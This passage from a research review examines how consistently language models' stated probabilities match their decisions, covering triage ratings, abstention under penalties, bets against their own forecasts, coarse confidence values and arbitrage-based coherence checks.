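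- **Drone navigation.** The model steered a drone across a grid in a wind it could not see.
- **Investment.** The model divided money among three assets with low, medium and high volatility.

The model chose a category itself only in the triage task. In the other two tasks, the researchers sorted flights and portfolios into five groups, from cautious to aggressive. The model also rated the danger of the drone's environment after the flight, so flying recklessly and hitting walls might have led it to give a higher rating.

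Each model did every task 30 times in each of three conditions (low, moderate and high risk), with no memory of earlier trials. The next table shows the standard deviation of the triage ratings as a percentage of their mean, and how often a model made its most common decision among trials with similar ratings.

| Model | Spread of triage ratings | Most common decision, triage | Most common decision, all tasks |
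|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 100% | 99.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.0% | 100% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.5% | 100% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.3% | 91% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.6% | 93% | 96.3% |
| Grok 4 | 12.1% | 66% | 80.3% |

Five of the six models were fairly stable in triage, while Grok 4 often gave different triage levels at similar ratings. The models were less consistently stable across tasks. Qwen3-Max's danger ratings in the drone task had a spread of 52% under identical conditions.

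These figures measure repeatability more than agreement between the rating and the decision. A model that gives the same two answers all 30 times it is shown a patient scores 100%, even if it gives a higher danger rating to a patient with a less urgent label than to one with a more urgent label. Testing only three conditions also leaves few chances for such an inversion to appear.

A second set of 100 trials per task, with varying conditions, is more informative. Sun and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's decisions and found that in every task, every model became more cautious as the danger rating rose. This is weaker than label-order consistency, since a model can become more cautious on average while many pairs are inverted. The researchers have published the data from each trial, so anyone could count the inverted triage pairs.

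The height of each curve showed how much risk a model accepted at a given rating. Five of the six models came in the same order in all three tasks, from Sonnet 4.5, the most cautious, to GPT-5.2, the most aggressive. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. If the rankings were random, there would be a 1 in 14,400 chance that five given models came in the same order in all three tasks. Because Grok 4 was left out after the results were seen, the calculation should allow for any of the six to be the exception, which raises the chance to at most 1 in 2,400.

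The meaning of the stable order is less clear, because a danger rating has no defined unit. Suppose two models give every patient the same triage level, but one rates every patient's danger ten points higher. The method would class that model as more willing to take risks, even though both models make the same decisions. A stated probability of a defined event would avoid this problem, because researchers could check both models' numbers against outcomes.

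### Words for given probabilities

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues had models put given probabilities into words. Each simulated forecast contained 100 values drawn from a beta distribution, a type of curve between 0 and 1. The curve's peak, set at one of ten points from 5% to 95%, represented the likelihood of the event. A second parameter, k, ranged from 50 to 950 and controlled how closely the values clustered around the peak.

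The models chose one phrase for the likelihood and one of seven phrases, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain", for the uncertainty of the forecast. They did this in six settings, such as floods, cancer and restaurant recommendations, at ten levels of randomness and with ten repetitions. The order scores below range from 0 to 1, and the last column shows how consistently a model chose the same likelihood phrase for the same prompt.

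| Model | Order, likelihood | Order, uncertainty | Repeatability, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.96 |

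These scores multiply the share of correctly ordered pairs by ln(phrases used)/ln 7, which penalizes unused phrases more harshly than the square-root version. A model that always picks the same phrase scores zero. Part of GPT-5.4's shortfall from 1 may come from phrases it didn't use in some runs, so its score of 0.96 doesn't mean that 4% of its pairs were out of order.

For likelihood, GPT-5.4 also did well by other standards. It assigned a single phrase to each peak value, and its use of the phrases differed from the probabilities that experts attach to them by only 0.08 on average, compared with 0.24 to 0.41 for the other models. But GPT-5.4's order score fell to 0.79 with a different five-phrase scale, so even the best result depends on which phrases the model can choose from.

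No model passed 0.40 for uncertainty, but that result depends on the definition of uncertainty. The score ranks forecasts by k, while the model's input shows only how spread out the values are. A forecast with its peak at 5% and a k of 250 has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for one with its peak at 45% and a k of 950. A model that calls the first forecast more certain is right about the spread, but the pair is scored as out of order. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues ranked the forecasts by variance instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, and three other models also passed 0.40.

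The penalty for unused phrases also affects these scores. Even the most spread-out forecasts had a standard deviation of only about seven points, so "completely uncertain" arguably fits none of them. A model that used only "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain", in perfect order, would score 0.36. Stating the peak and k in the prompt did not improve the scores, and Cerda-Mardini and colleagues infer that models have trouble choosing words rather than summarising the values. But the scores would also fail to improve if the models were reasonably avoiding extreme phrases.

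*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* uses a round-trip test in which a model turns a number into a word and then, in a separate query, turns the word back into a number. The two numbers can differ without contradiction. For example, if a model calls everything from 60% to 80% "likely" and reads "likely" as 70%, then 62% comes back as 70% because the word covers a range and can't preserve the exact number.

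### Words and numbers from evidence

When a model chooses a word directly from the evidence, it can misjudge the evidence as well as choose the wrong word for its judgment. Models chose words this way in the test by He and colleagues, which used 7,680 pairs from five datasets and three sizes of Qwen model. The verbal ratings were in order for 87.6% of the pairs. This share was lowest, at 80.8%, for the 4-billion-parameter model on stock movements, and highest, at 94.2%, for the 32-billion-parameter model on common-sense questions.

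The test is lenient because ties count as correct. A model that always answered "neutral" would score 100%, and one that picked among the seven phrases at random would score 57%. The comparisons are also fairly easy, because none involves a trade-off between factors.

He and colleagues also tested the probabilities that models state, using harder pairs in which both descriptions favoured the same outcome. Human annotators had judged which description supported that outcome more strongly, or whether the two were equal. The researchers checked whether a model's probabilities led to the same judgment on 500 common-sense examples. They used macro F1, which averages performance over the three possible judgments and equals 1 if all are right. The probabilities stated by Qwen-3-32B scored 0.39, those from GPT-5.2 with step-by-step reasoning scored 0.40, and random guessing scored 0.33.

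On common-sense questions, Qwen-3-32B's words were nearly always in order, but its numbers ranked evidence only slightly better than chance. Most of this gap could come from differences between the tests rather than between words and numbers. The verbal test accepts ties, while the numerical test requires the model to recognise when two descriptions are equally strong. Two separate estimates may differ by a few points for no good reason. A fair comparison would collect words and numbers for the same pairs.

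### Answering when errors are expensive

Wang and colleagues tested whether models apply the right threshold. In their test, RiskEval, a model may answer a question or abstain. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining earns nothing. If the model's confidence in its answer is c, answering earns on average

c · 1 − (1 − c) · λ = c(1 + λ) − λ.

This is positive only if c > λ/(1 + λ), so the model should abstain below that level. This threshold has the same form as F/(F + M), where a wrong answer is the false alarm and a lost correct answer is the miss. A penalty of 1 point puts the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 10 at 91% and a penalty of 100 at 99%.

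The ten models included Gemini 3 Flash, two models from DeepSeek and small versions of GPT-5. They answered graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The prompt gave the penalty but not the threshold. Wang and colleagues then compared each decision with the one implied by the model's stated confidence.

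The following results are averages over penalties of at least 10 points. "Regret" means own-belief regret on the probability scale, in points divided by 1 + λ.

| Model and test | Stated confidence | Decisions that fit it | Regret | Points earned | Points if it had followed its confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, GPQA | 0.675 | 0.5% | 0.284 | −0.274 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5 nano, HLE | 0.506 | 19.2% | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
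| Gemini 3 Flash, GPQA | 0.945 | 42.0% | 0.029 | −0.063 | 0.007 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, HLE | 0.888 | 40.3% | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking, GPQA | 0.916 | 21.2% | 0.048 | −0.262 | −0.030 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking, HLE | 0.935 | 49.2% | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

GPT-5 nano on GPQA is the clearest failure. Its average confidence of 67.5% was close to its accuracy, but it answered nearly all the questions even though its reported confidence implied that it should have abstained on almost every one.

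On HLE, Qwen3-Next had the lowest regret of the ten models but still lost 0.79 points per question. Its confidence was far too high, so answering seemed nearly reasonable given that confidence. GPT-5 nano gave more realistic confidence on HLE and had the highest regret. Low regret therefore doesn't mean that an overconfident model makes good decisions. The last two columns separate overconfidence from the failure to act on stated confidence. GPT-5 nano would have avoided almost all of its loss by following its own confidence, but Qwen3-Next would have avoided only about half.

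A model can score higher by ignoring its stated confidence. GPT-5 nano was underconfident on the school mathematics problems, with an average confidence of 81% even though it got nearly all of them right. Averaged over all penalties, it earned 0.434 points and would have earned 0.425 if it had followed its stated confidence.

The models' confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, which is appropriate because the penalty does not affect whether an answer is right. The models' decisions hardly changed either. Wang and colleagues then instructed the models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain, but this made almost no difference.

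One possible reason is that both versions of the prompt also told the model to give its "best answer". A model could have treated this as an instruction to answer every question. If so, the experiment partly measures which of two conflicting instructions the model follows. A prompt that presented answering and abstaining as equal options would help to test this explanation.

### Bets against stated forecasts

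*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models bet in line with their own forecasts. Five of the seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, date from 2024, so much of the evidence concerns older models. The other two are Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. The revised version uses 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic will have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027.

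The researchers first asked for the probability of "yes". Separately, they gave the model a market price and asked it to bet part of $100 on "yes" or "no". If the model believes p and the market price of "yes" is m, it should bet on "yes" when p is above m and on "no" when p is below m. To maximise the expected logarithm of its wealth, it should stake this share of its money:

(p − m)/(1 − m) on "yes", or (m − p)/m on "no".

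With a belief of 0.554 and a price of 0.454, for example, the best bet is $18.30 on "yes". Most of the models could apply this rule when the probability was obvious, as with a fair coin. (One of the two worked examples in the coin prompt is wrong. For a belief of 0.15 and a price of 0.25, it recommends $13.30 on "no", but the formula gives $40. The coin called for a bet on "yes", so the correct answer to the test was unaffected.)

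According to the paper's first version, no model bet more than 79% of the time on the side its own probability favoured on the real questions, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. Never betting would also have been closer than most models' bets were to the bet that maximises the logarithm of wealth.

Updating on the market price would not explain the reversals, but noise could explain some of them. A sensible forecaster might treat the price as evidence and move towards it, which would change the size of the bet but not its direction. A model whose belief is 60% might revise it to 50% after seeing a price of 45%, but "yes" would still be the better bet. Noise can change the direction when the belief is close to the price. If a model states 46% in one run and 44% in another, it is on different sides of a 45% price. Counting only questions where the belief and the price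 are far apart would show how many of the reversals are due to noise.

Noise in the bets is a less likely cause. The models tended to choose the same side whether the goal was to maximise money or its logarithm, with a correlation of about 85–90%. Their bets were therefore consistent with each other, but not with their earlier forecasts. In the revised paper, the model is told to form its own estimate before betting, but the analysis uses the forecast from the other conversation. A bet could therefore follow from the model's new estimate and still contradict its earlier forecast.

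The first version described the market to the models as fair, which could have implied that the price was correct and neither side was worth a bet. The prompt in the revised version says that the market may not reflect the true odds. Pal and colleagues still conclude that models often act inconsistently with their confidence. They report the same inconsistency, to varying degrees, in a test where models could look up the answers to 400 trivia questions when unsure.

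### Defending doubtful answers

In another experiment, Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models changed them. A consistent model should keep its confident answers at least as often as its doubtful ones. The researchers divided each model's answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between a group's confidence and how often the model kept its answers. A correlation of 1 means the model kept its answers more often with each step up in confidence, and −1 means it kept them less often with each step.

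The correlations with token probabilities, averaged over four sets of questions, were 0.88 for GPT-4o mini, 0.84 for GPT-4o, 0.56 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the three open-weight models, they ranged from 0.04 (Llama) to 0.76 (Gemma 2 9B). So most models defended confident answers more often, but some results on single datasets showed the opposite.

The most striking reversal was Llama's on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. Its correlation was −0.89, so it tended to defend the answers it doubted and give up those it was sure of. But when the researchers instead measured confidence by asking the question 100 times and counting matching answers, the correlation was +0.64, so by this measure Llama tended to defend the answers it was more confident in.

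Other negative results may be due to chance. With ten groups, a correlation has to be above about 0.65 or below about −0.65 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level. Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation of −0.17 on graduate-level science questions is much closer to zero than that. Dividing answers into equal-sized groups can also exaggerate small differences in confidence. If a model gives most of its answers a confidence above 99%, most of the groups differ by a fraction of a percentage point, so their order means little.

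Asking the open-weight models to state their confidence after answering raised the average correlation by 0.19 when the researchers measured confidence by sampling, but by only 0.01 with token probabilities. About two-thirds of the 0.19 gain came from the graduate-level science questions, so it may not carry over to other tasks.

### Differences in task, elicitation and model

The results look less contradictory when arranged by where the number came from and what the task required.

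| Experiment | Source of the number | Threshold required | Agreement of decisions with the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts to write code | Model, on the same line as the decision | 50% | Nearly complete |
| Phrases for given probabilities | Prompt | Left to the model | Very high for GPT-5.4, often poor for small models |
| Triage levels | Model, during the same task | Left to the model | Repeatable for five of six models |
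| RiskEval, high penalties | Model, in the same answer | 91% to 99% | 12% to 62% on HLE |
| Bets on forecasts | Model, in a separate query | The market price | At most 79% choose the right side |

The required threshold seems to matter most. At a 50% threshold, the model only has to do whatever is more likely to succeed. Barkan and colleagues' contracts required only this, and in RiskEval, too, decisions mostly matched the stated confidence when the penalty was 5 points or less. The failures came when the model had to decline to act despite being fairly confident.

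However, capable models can adjust their thresholds in some tasks. In Smolin and Wilder's kidney-screening experiment, the strongest of the three models they plotted came close to the instructed thresholds of 5% to 33%. Raising the penalty for a miss in that experiment called for more screening, whereas raising the penalty in RiskEval called for more abstention. A model generally inclined to act would make the first change more easily than the second. To test this, an evaluator could ask the same questions in two forms, one where the cautious choice is to act and one where it is to do nothing.

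RiskEval also shows that a model can contradict its stated probability even when it gives the probability and the decision together. Asking for them separately does not necessarily produce contradictions. When Yamin and colleagues did this, the models still mostly became more likely to diagnose a disease than to rule it out as their stated probability rose. These models had no market price to respond to and no stake to calculate, which may be why their decisions were more consistent with their probabilities than those of the betting models.

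The type of number also affects how many contradictions an experiment can detect. *TRIAGE* (2026) reports that stated probabilities tend to repeat a few values, which leaves many patients tied. On a set of hospital records, the token probabilities from the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took 1,375 distinct values, and the seven most common covered only 10.5% of the answers. An evaluator who uses token probabilities will therefore find fewer ties but also count inversions based on tiny, perhaps meaningless differences.

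Sampling may be the better choice where it is practical. In Pal and colleagues' challenge experiment, the average correlation for the three open-weight models was 0.61 with sampled confidence and 0.41 with token probabilities on the same questions. Good calibration did not reliably predict consistent behaviour in their experiments, so evaluators can't choose a method by its calibration error alone.

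More capable models did better in several of these experiments, but not all. GPT-5.4 was much better than the other models at choosing words for probabilities, and the larger Qwen models ordered their verbal ratings more consistently than the smaller ones. But GPT-4o mini defended its answers more consistently than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, and Qwen3-4B ordered likelihood phrases better than GPT-4.1 mini. RiskEval mostly tested small or inexpensive models from 2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones, so its results may not describe current frontier models.

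## Why the number and the label come apart

Most of the experiments described so far measured how often a model's stated probability conflicts with its decision, not why. The number may be too coarse, come from a different prompt than the label, depend on how the question is worded, or measure something other than the chance of the event. Researchers have observed all four effects, and in some cases they have shown a cause by changing only one feature of the prompt. But none of the studies below tested whether these effects produce inverted pairs between risk labels and stated probabilities, so that connection remains a conjecture.

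### Coarse numbers

A model that writes its confidence as text tends to reuse a few round numbers. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B label SST-2 film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence in each label. The model used only eight confidence values, from 60% to 98%, and gave exactly 95% for more than half of the reviews. Across four datasets, its five most common values made up 92% of its confidence scores on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same pattern.

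With so many tied confidence scores, a user has few thresholds to choose from. When the 23.6% of film reviews with the lowest confidence were rejected, the remaining labels were 97.9% accurate. To reach 98%, the user had to move to the next available threshold and reject 39.7%.

Tied confidence scores can also distort comparisons between methods. Merdjanovska and colleagues used the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the remaining labels as the evaluator rejects more of the least confident ones. By convention, accuracy is 100% when no labels remain. Suppose a model states 95% confidence for every label and gets 70% of them right. No threshold can separate the labels, so the curve stays at 70% until none remain, and the area under it is 0.70. If the evaluator instead draws a straight line from 70% to 100%, the area is 0.85, although the model's confidence contains no information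 about which labels are right.

Switching from straight lines to steps changed the ranking of the five methods. The method of asking four times and counting how often the same label came up fell from first place (0.808) to last (0.683). Averaging the stated confidence over several answers rose from fourth place to first, though its score hardly changed (from 0.741 to 0.734). The token probability of the label scored 0.723 with both because it rarely produces ties.

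Some of the lost detail is still available in the probabilities of the digits. Merdjanovska and colleagues replace the written number with a weighted average:

confidence in percent = Σ 10d · P(first digit is d) + Σ d · P(second digit is d)

Suppose the model writes "95". For the first digit, it gave 9 a probability of 0.8 and 8 a probability of 0.2. For the second, it gave 5 a probability of 0.7 and 0 a probability of 0.3. The weighted confidence is (0.8 × 90) + (0.2 × 80) + (0.7 × 5) + (0.3 × 0) = 91.5%. This is an approximation, because the model computed the second digit's probabilities with 9 as the first digit. The formula also counts the first digit of "100" as a single ten, so an evaluator would need to handle that answer separately.

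On the four datasets, this method increased the number of distinct values from 8–12 to 630–2,227. A user of the film-review labels could then reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of them instead of 39.7%. The average area under the stepwise curve rose from 0.713 to 0.736, but AUC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670 and ECE stayed almost the same. The method therefore restores resolution more than it improves the underlying estimate.

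Coarse numbers alone do not make a model contradict its labels. All eight of Qwen3-32B's values for the film reviews were at least 60%. After conversion to the probability that a review is positive, every review labelled "positive" is at 60% or above and every review labelled "negative" is at 40% or below, so no "negative" review can have a higher probability of being positive than a "positive" one.

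Inversions can arise when a model chooses the label separately and picks between neighbouring round numbers partly at random. Suppose it estimates a risk of 32% for a patient it labels "low" and 33% for one it labels "high", but only ever writes 30% or 35%. If it writes 35% for the first patient 40% of the time and for the second 60% of the time, its answers match its estimates on average. In a single round of answers, however, the two patients receive the same number 48% of the time, and 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4) the "low" patient receives 35% and the "high" patient 30%. Researchers have observed the reuse of round numbers in several models, but this account of how it produces inversions is a conjecture.

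### Separate readouts

When a model gives a label and a probability in the same answer, whichever it writes first can influence the other. This can't happen when the model gives them in separate conversations. Training may encourage the two to agree, but nothing in the process of generating text requires them to.

Kim and Kang tested the effect of the prompt directly. They took each model's answer to a factual question, along with its stated confidence, and calculated the token probability of that same answer after different prompts, using the geometric mean for answers of several tokens. The main experiment covered 20 combinations of five open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four sets of questions.

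| Score for the same answers | Average score | AUC for right against wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | – | 0.702 |

Stated confidence looks better than token probability in one context and worse in the other, even though the answers and stated numbers were the same in both. Token probability had a higher AUC after the original prompt in all 20 combinations, so the prompt changed the ranking of the answers by token probability, not only the level of their scores.

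Most of the change came from adding an instruction to give a short guess. Moving the word "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply had little effect. One likely reason is that chat models often reply to a bare question with a full sentence, so a one-word answer is an improbable opening even when it is right. Larger models of up to 72 billion parameters also showed the shift, but all the questions had short answers and none of the models reasoned before answering.

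This is experimental evidence that a token's probability depends on the prompt. An evaluator who takes the probability of "high" from one prompt and the label from another may find contradictions caused by the difference between the prompts.

A written label can also conflict with a number the same model gets right elsewhere. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions about probabilities with how the models completed a text based on the same facts. One example concerned the mental health of hospital workers, 18% of whom worked on surgical wards. The rates were 13% for anxiety and 8% for burnout on those wards, and 10% and 16% elsewhere. For a worker called Sam, whose ward is unknown, the chances are

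anxiety: 0.18 × 13% + 0.82 × 10% = 10.5%
burnout: 0.18 × 8% + 0.82 × 16% = 14.6%.

When asked for Sam's chance of anxiety, Llama-3.3-70B assigned a token probability of 99.96% to the correct option, 11%. Mondal and colleagues then had the model complete a sentence naming Sam's most likely condition, and it assigned "anxiety" a probability of 99.08%. In the explanation that followed, the model calculated the chances of both conditions correctly but still concluded that anxiety was more likely.

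The pattern was common among the ten open-weight models tested. On tasks like this one, the models usually chose the right probability but rarely gave the most likely diagnosis the highest token probability. This comparison avoids Wagner and Abend's biased-coin problem because it only requires the most likely outcome to rank first.

However, the sentence is harder to complete than the multiple-choice question is to answer. The question asks for the chance of one condition, while the sentence requires the model to compare all three and name one without first calculating. A fairer test would let the model calculate first, or use a multiple-choice question about which condition is most likely. The experiment shows that a correct number in one prompt does not guarantee a matching label in another, but the added difficulty may explain much of the mismatch. Separate prompts cannot be the only cause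 of contradictions, since the models in RiskEval contradicted their stated confidence within a single answer.

### Equivalent questions with different probabilities

Even when the method of reading the probability stays the same, two questions with the same logical content can receive different answers. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, documented this in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models, all long since surpassed. They asked for the probabilities of pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England, and of their combinations. Probability theory requires, for example, that

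P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

The models' answers tended to give totals above zero when an identity had more plus signs than minus signs, and totals near zero when the signs balanced. People make the same kind of error. Zhu and Griffiths suggest an explanation from psychology, the Bayesian Sampler, in which a judge draws N imaginary samples of an event and blends the result with a prior centred on 50%. If the underlying probability is θ and β is the strength of the prior, the average answer is

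(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β).

With N = 8 and β = 1, an underlying probability of 5% becomes 14%, and one of 90% becomes 82%. Every answer moves towards 50%, but the order stays the same. The blending adds 0.1 for each term with a plus sign and subtracts 0.1 for each term with a minus sign, so the identity above comes to 0.1 instead of zero. The formula also predicts that repeated answers vary most near 50%, and the models' answers matched this prediction. Zhu and Griffiths note that their data do not rule out a rival theory based on noise, so the mechanism is a conjecture.

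A more recent study, *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026), compared Qwen3.8-27B with Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that answers yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions with probabilities instead of text. The test used 160 items about sentence pairs and medical abstracts, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For each label X, the researchers asked whether the label was X, whether it was not X, and whether it was one of the other two (Y or Z). They also asked which of the three labels applied. For Qwen, they used token probabilities on every question, and on the "X" and "not X" questions they also used the probabilities that Qwen stated.

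| Comparison | Jev | Qwen, token probability | Qwen, stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of "X" plus "not X" from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs with "yes" to both or "no" to both, out of 480 | 32 | 200 | 57 |
| Average gap between "not X" and "Y or Z" | 0.060 | 0.106 | – |
| Average gap between yes-or-no and multiple choice | 0.091 | 0.131 | – |

Jev was the most consistent on negation, but random variation does not explain its errors. Its repeated answers varied so little that random variation alone would have produced a distance of about 0.013, whereas the observed distance was 0.064.

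Qwen's token probabilities and stated probabilities erred in opposite directions. By token probability, the model answered "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 pairs and "yes" to both in 4. By stated probability, it answered "yes" to both in 47 pairs and "no" to both in 10. So part of the inconsistency comes from how Li and colleagues obtained the number, not from the model's estimate of the facts.

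Shrinkage towards 50% can explain some of Jev's errors. Since exactly one of three labels applies, the probabilities for "X" should average 1/3 and those for "not X" and "Y or Z" should average 2/3. Jev's average for "X" was 0.380. A linear shrinkage that moves 1/3 to 0.380 would move 2/3 to 0.620, which is close to Jev's average of 0.624 for "Y or Z". But its average for "not X", which means the same thing, was 0.674. Shrinkage doesn't explain this five-point difference between the two wordings.

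Li and colleagues used only one wording for negation and one for alternatives, and an earlier audit of Jev found that rewording a question changed its answers as much as negating it did. Some apparent failures of logic may therefore be sensitivity to wording. Wording can also affect stated confidence. Kim and Kang found that, on one set of trivia questions, replacing a correct answer with another accepted form of it changed models' confidence in the answer by 0.11 on average.

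CoherenceBench contains related tests of confidence in answers. Matta, Naphade and Zou report in *Rethinking LLM Confidence* that models were less confident on logically easier questions 31% of the time, and that common methods of reducing calibration error left these violations unchanged. Their fuller account, *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), shows that the 31% comes from sampling. They asked a Qwen model each question 16 times and used the share of matching answers as its confidence. The harder questions needed two steps, such as identifying a film's director and then the director's birthplace. The easier versions supplied the correct answer to the first step.

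The violation rate was only 4.9% when measured with stated confidence. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the model stated a confidence near 100% for almost everything. Equal numbers pass the test, so coarse numbers again hide contradictions.

The 31% may also overstate the problem, because some of it could be sampling noise. If a model has a 90% chance of giving its preferred answer in each sample, on both the harder and the easier question, then with 16 samples per question that answer's share will be lower on the easier question about 38% of the time by chance. Matta and colleagues argue against sampling noise as the explanation, but their evidence concerns a different measure, sensitivity to paraphrase, which did not shrink as they took more samples.

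A drop in confidence can also be reasonable. Suppose a model names Smith as the film's director with high confidence and can correctly state where Smith was born. The easier question reveals that the director was Jones, whose birthplace the model can't state. The model's confidence should then fall, because the new information shows that its first answer was wrong.

### Bets against inconsistent forecasts

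Different probability identities produce errors on different scales, so the errors are hard to compare or combine. Arbitrage checks solve this by treating each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. If the prices are inconsistent, a bettor can place a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that makes a profit whatever happens.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied this idea to forecasts of stock returns. They gave models 60 past daily returns, scaled by their standard deviation, and asked in separate conversations how likely the next one was to fall in various ranges. One set of answers was:

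- between −1 and 0: 0.4000
- between 0 and 1: 0.3833
- between −1 and 1: 0.8167

A bettor can buy the first two tickets for a total of $0.7833 and sell the third for $0.8167. The first two together always pay the same amount as the third, so the bettor keeps the $0.0334 difference. Dividing by the three tickets gives a profit of $0.011 per dollar of stake, which is the measure of incoherence.

The three probabilities equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. Since the prompt listed 60 returns, the model may have counted the past days in each range and miscounted in one of the conversations. If so, the contradiction came from a counting error rather than uncertainty about the stock.

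Across 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but models with lower arbitrage profits tended to have better scores (rank correlation 0.91). The accuracy results may favour some newer models because their training data could include the period they were asked to forecast.

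Earlier work found a weaker and less regular relationship. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 on ten kinds of logical relation, using questions about news and politics. The combined arbitrage measure correlated with the Brier score at 0.62 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on questions written from news articles. The correlations for individual checks varied widely. Checks of conditional probabilities had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on the two sets, while checks of negation had correlations of 0.60 and −0.36.

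More capable models may simply be both more accurate and more consistent. In a small experiment, Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove possible arbitrage. This made the forecasts more consistent on the relations used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other relations. A low arbitrage profit is useful for comparing forecasters, but making a model's forecasts consistent doesn't necessarily supply knowledge it lacks.

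Andrews and Sarkar's experiments also show that the prompt can cause incoherence. They added irrelevant notes to the questions for GPT-OSS-120B, such as that the person asking had drunk coffee or had a phone battery at 70%. Most of the notes significantly increased the arbitrage profit, in some cases about tenfold. Asking about all 14 ranges in one query reduced the profit almost to zero. Averaging repeated answers reduced it only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. In that model, at least, the contradictions were mostly stable responses to the wording. The gaps between overall and subgroup estimates that Yamin and colleagues found in their total-probability check may partly reflect the same sensitivity.

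Asking for a risk label instead of a probability also changes the form of the question, so it is reasonable to expect the model's assessment to change. However, these studies varied the wording of probability questions and did not test how models go from a probability to a label.

### Confidence as commitment to an answer

The number may also be a poor measure of the chance that an answer is correct because it mostly reflects how ready the model is to stand by that answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this with a design adapted from animal experiments. A model first answered a question and stated its confidence, without knowing that another decision would follow. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a fictitious user (commit) or abstain.

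Kumaran then calculated two AUC values for the first-stage confidence, one for predicting whether the model would commit and one for predicting whether the answer was right. The AUC for commitment was higher by an average of 0.16 across eight models, four sets of questions and several prompt formats. This difference, called the decision–truth gap, was close to zero for token probabilities.

Even a perfectly calibrated model can have a positive gap, so the gap alone does not show that confidence measures the wrong thing. Suppose such a model states 60% confidence for ten answers and 80% for another ten, and commits only to the second ten. Its confidence predicts commitment perfectly, with an AUC of 1. But six of the first ten answers are right and two of the second ten are wrong, so the AUC for correctness is only 0.62, and the gap is 0.38.

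Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the token probability could explain and tested whether the remainder predicted commitment and correctness. In the four models that did not reason before answering, the remainder still predicted commitment, with a median AUC of 0.64, but its median AUC for correctness was 0.49, about the same as guessing. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should not have predicted commitment much better than correctness.

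This argument works only if the token probability captures most of the model's evidence about whether its answer is right. That seems reasonable for the four models without reasoning, where token probability predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. For reasoning models, stated confidence was the better predictor in four of seven comparisons, so the same test is less convincing.

Measurements inside Gemma 4 support the commitment account. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations just after an answer, before any mention of abstaining, predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUC of 0.94. A similar classifier for correctness reached only 0.66. Kumaran also shifted the activations along a direction associated with stated confidence but not with token probability. Shifting them towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. This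 is evidence, though only from one model, that an internal state linked to stated confidence can affect the decision to abstain.

Kim and Kang's results with supplied answers support the same conclusion. On questions the models had answered wrongly, their stated confidence was 0.04 higher for their own answer than for another model's wrong answer. The models were not told where either answer came from, so familiarity may explain the difference.

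If confidence tracks commitment, the reported probability should match the model's label better than it matches the outcome. Barkan and colleagues' code contracts fit this pattern, since decisions there closely followed overconfident estimates. Commitment therefore explains poor calibration better than it explains inverted pairs.

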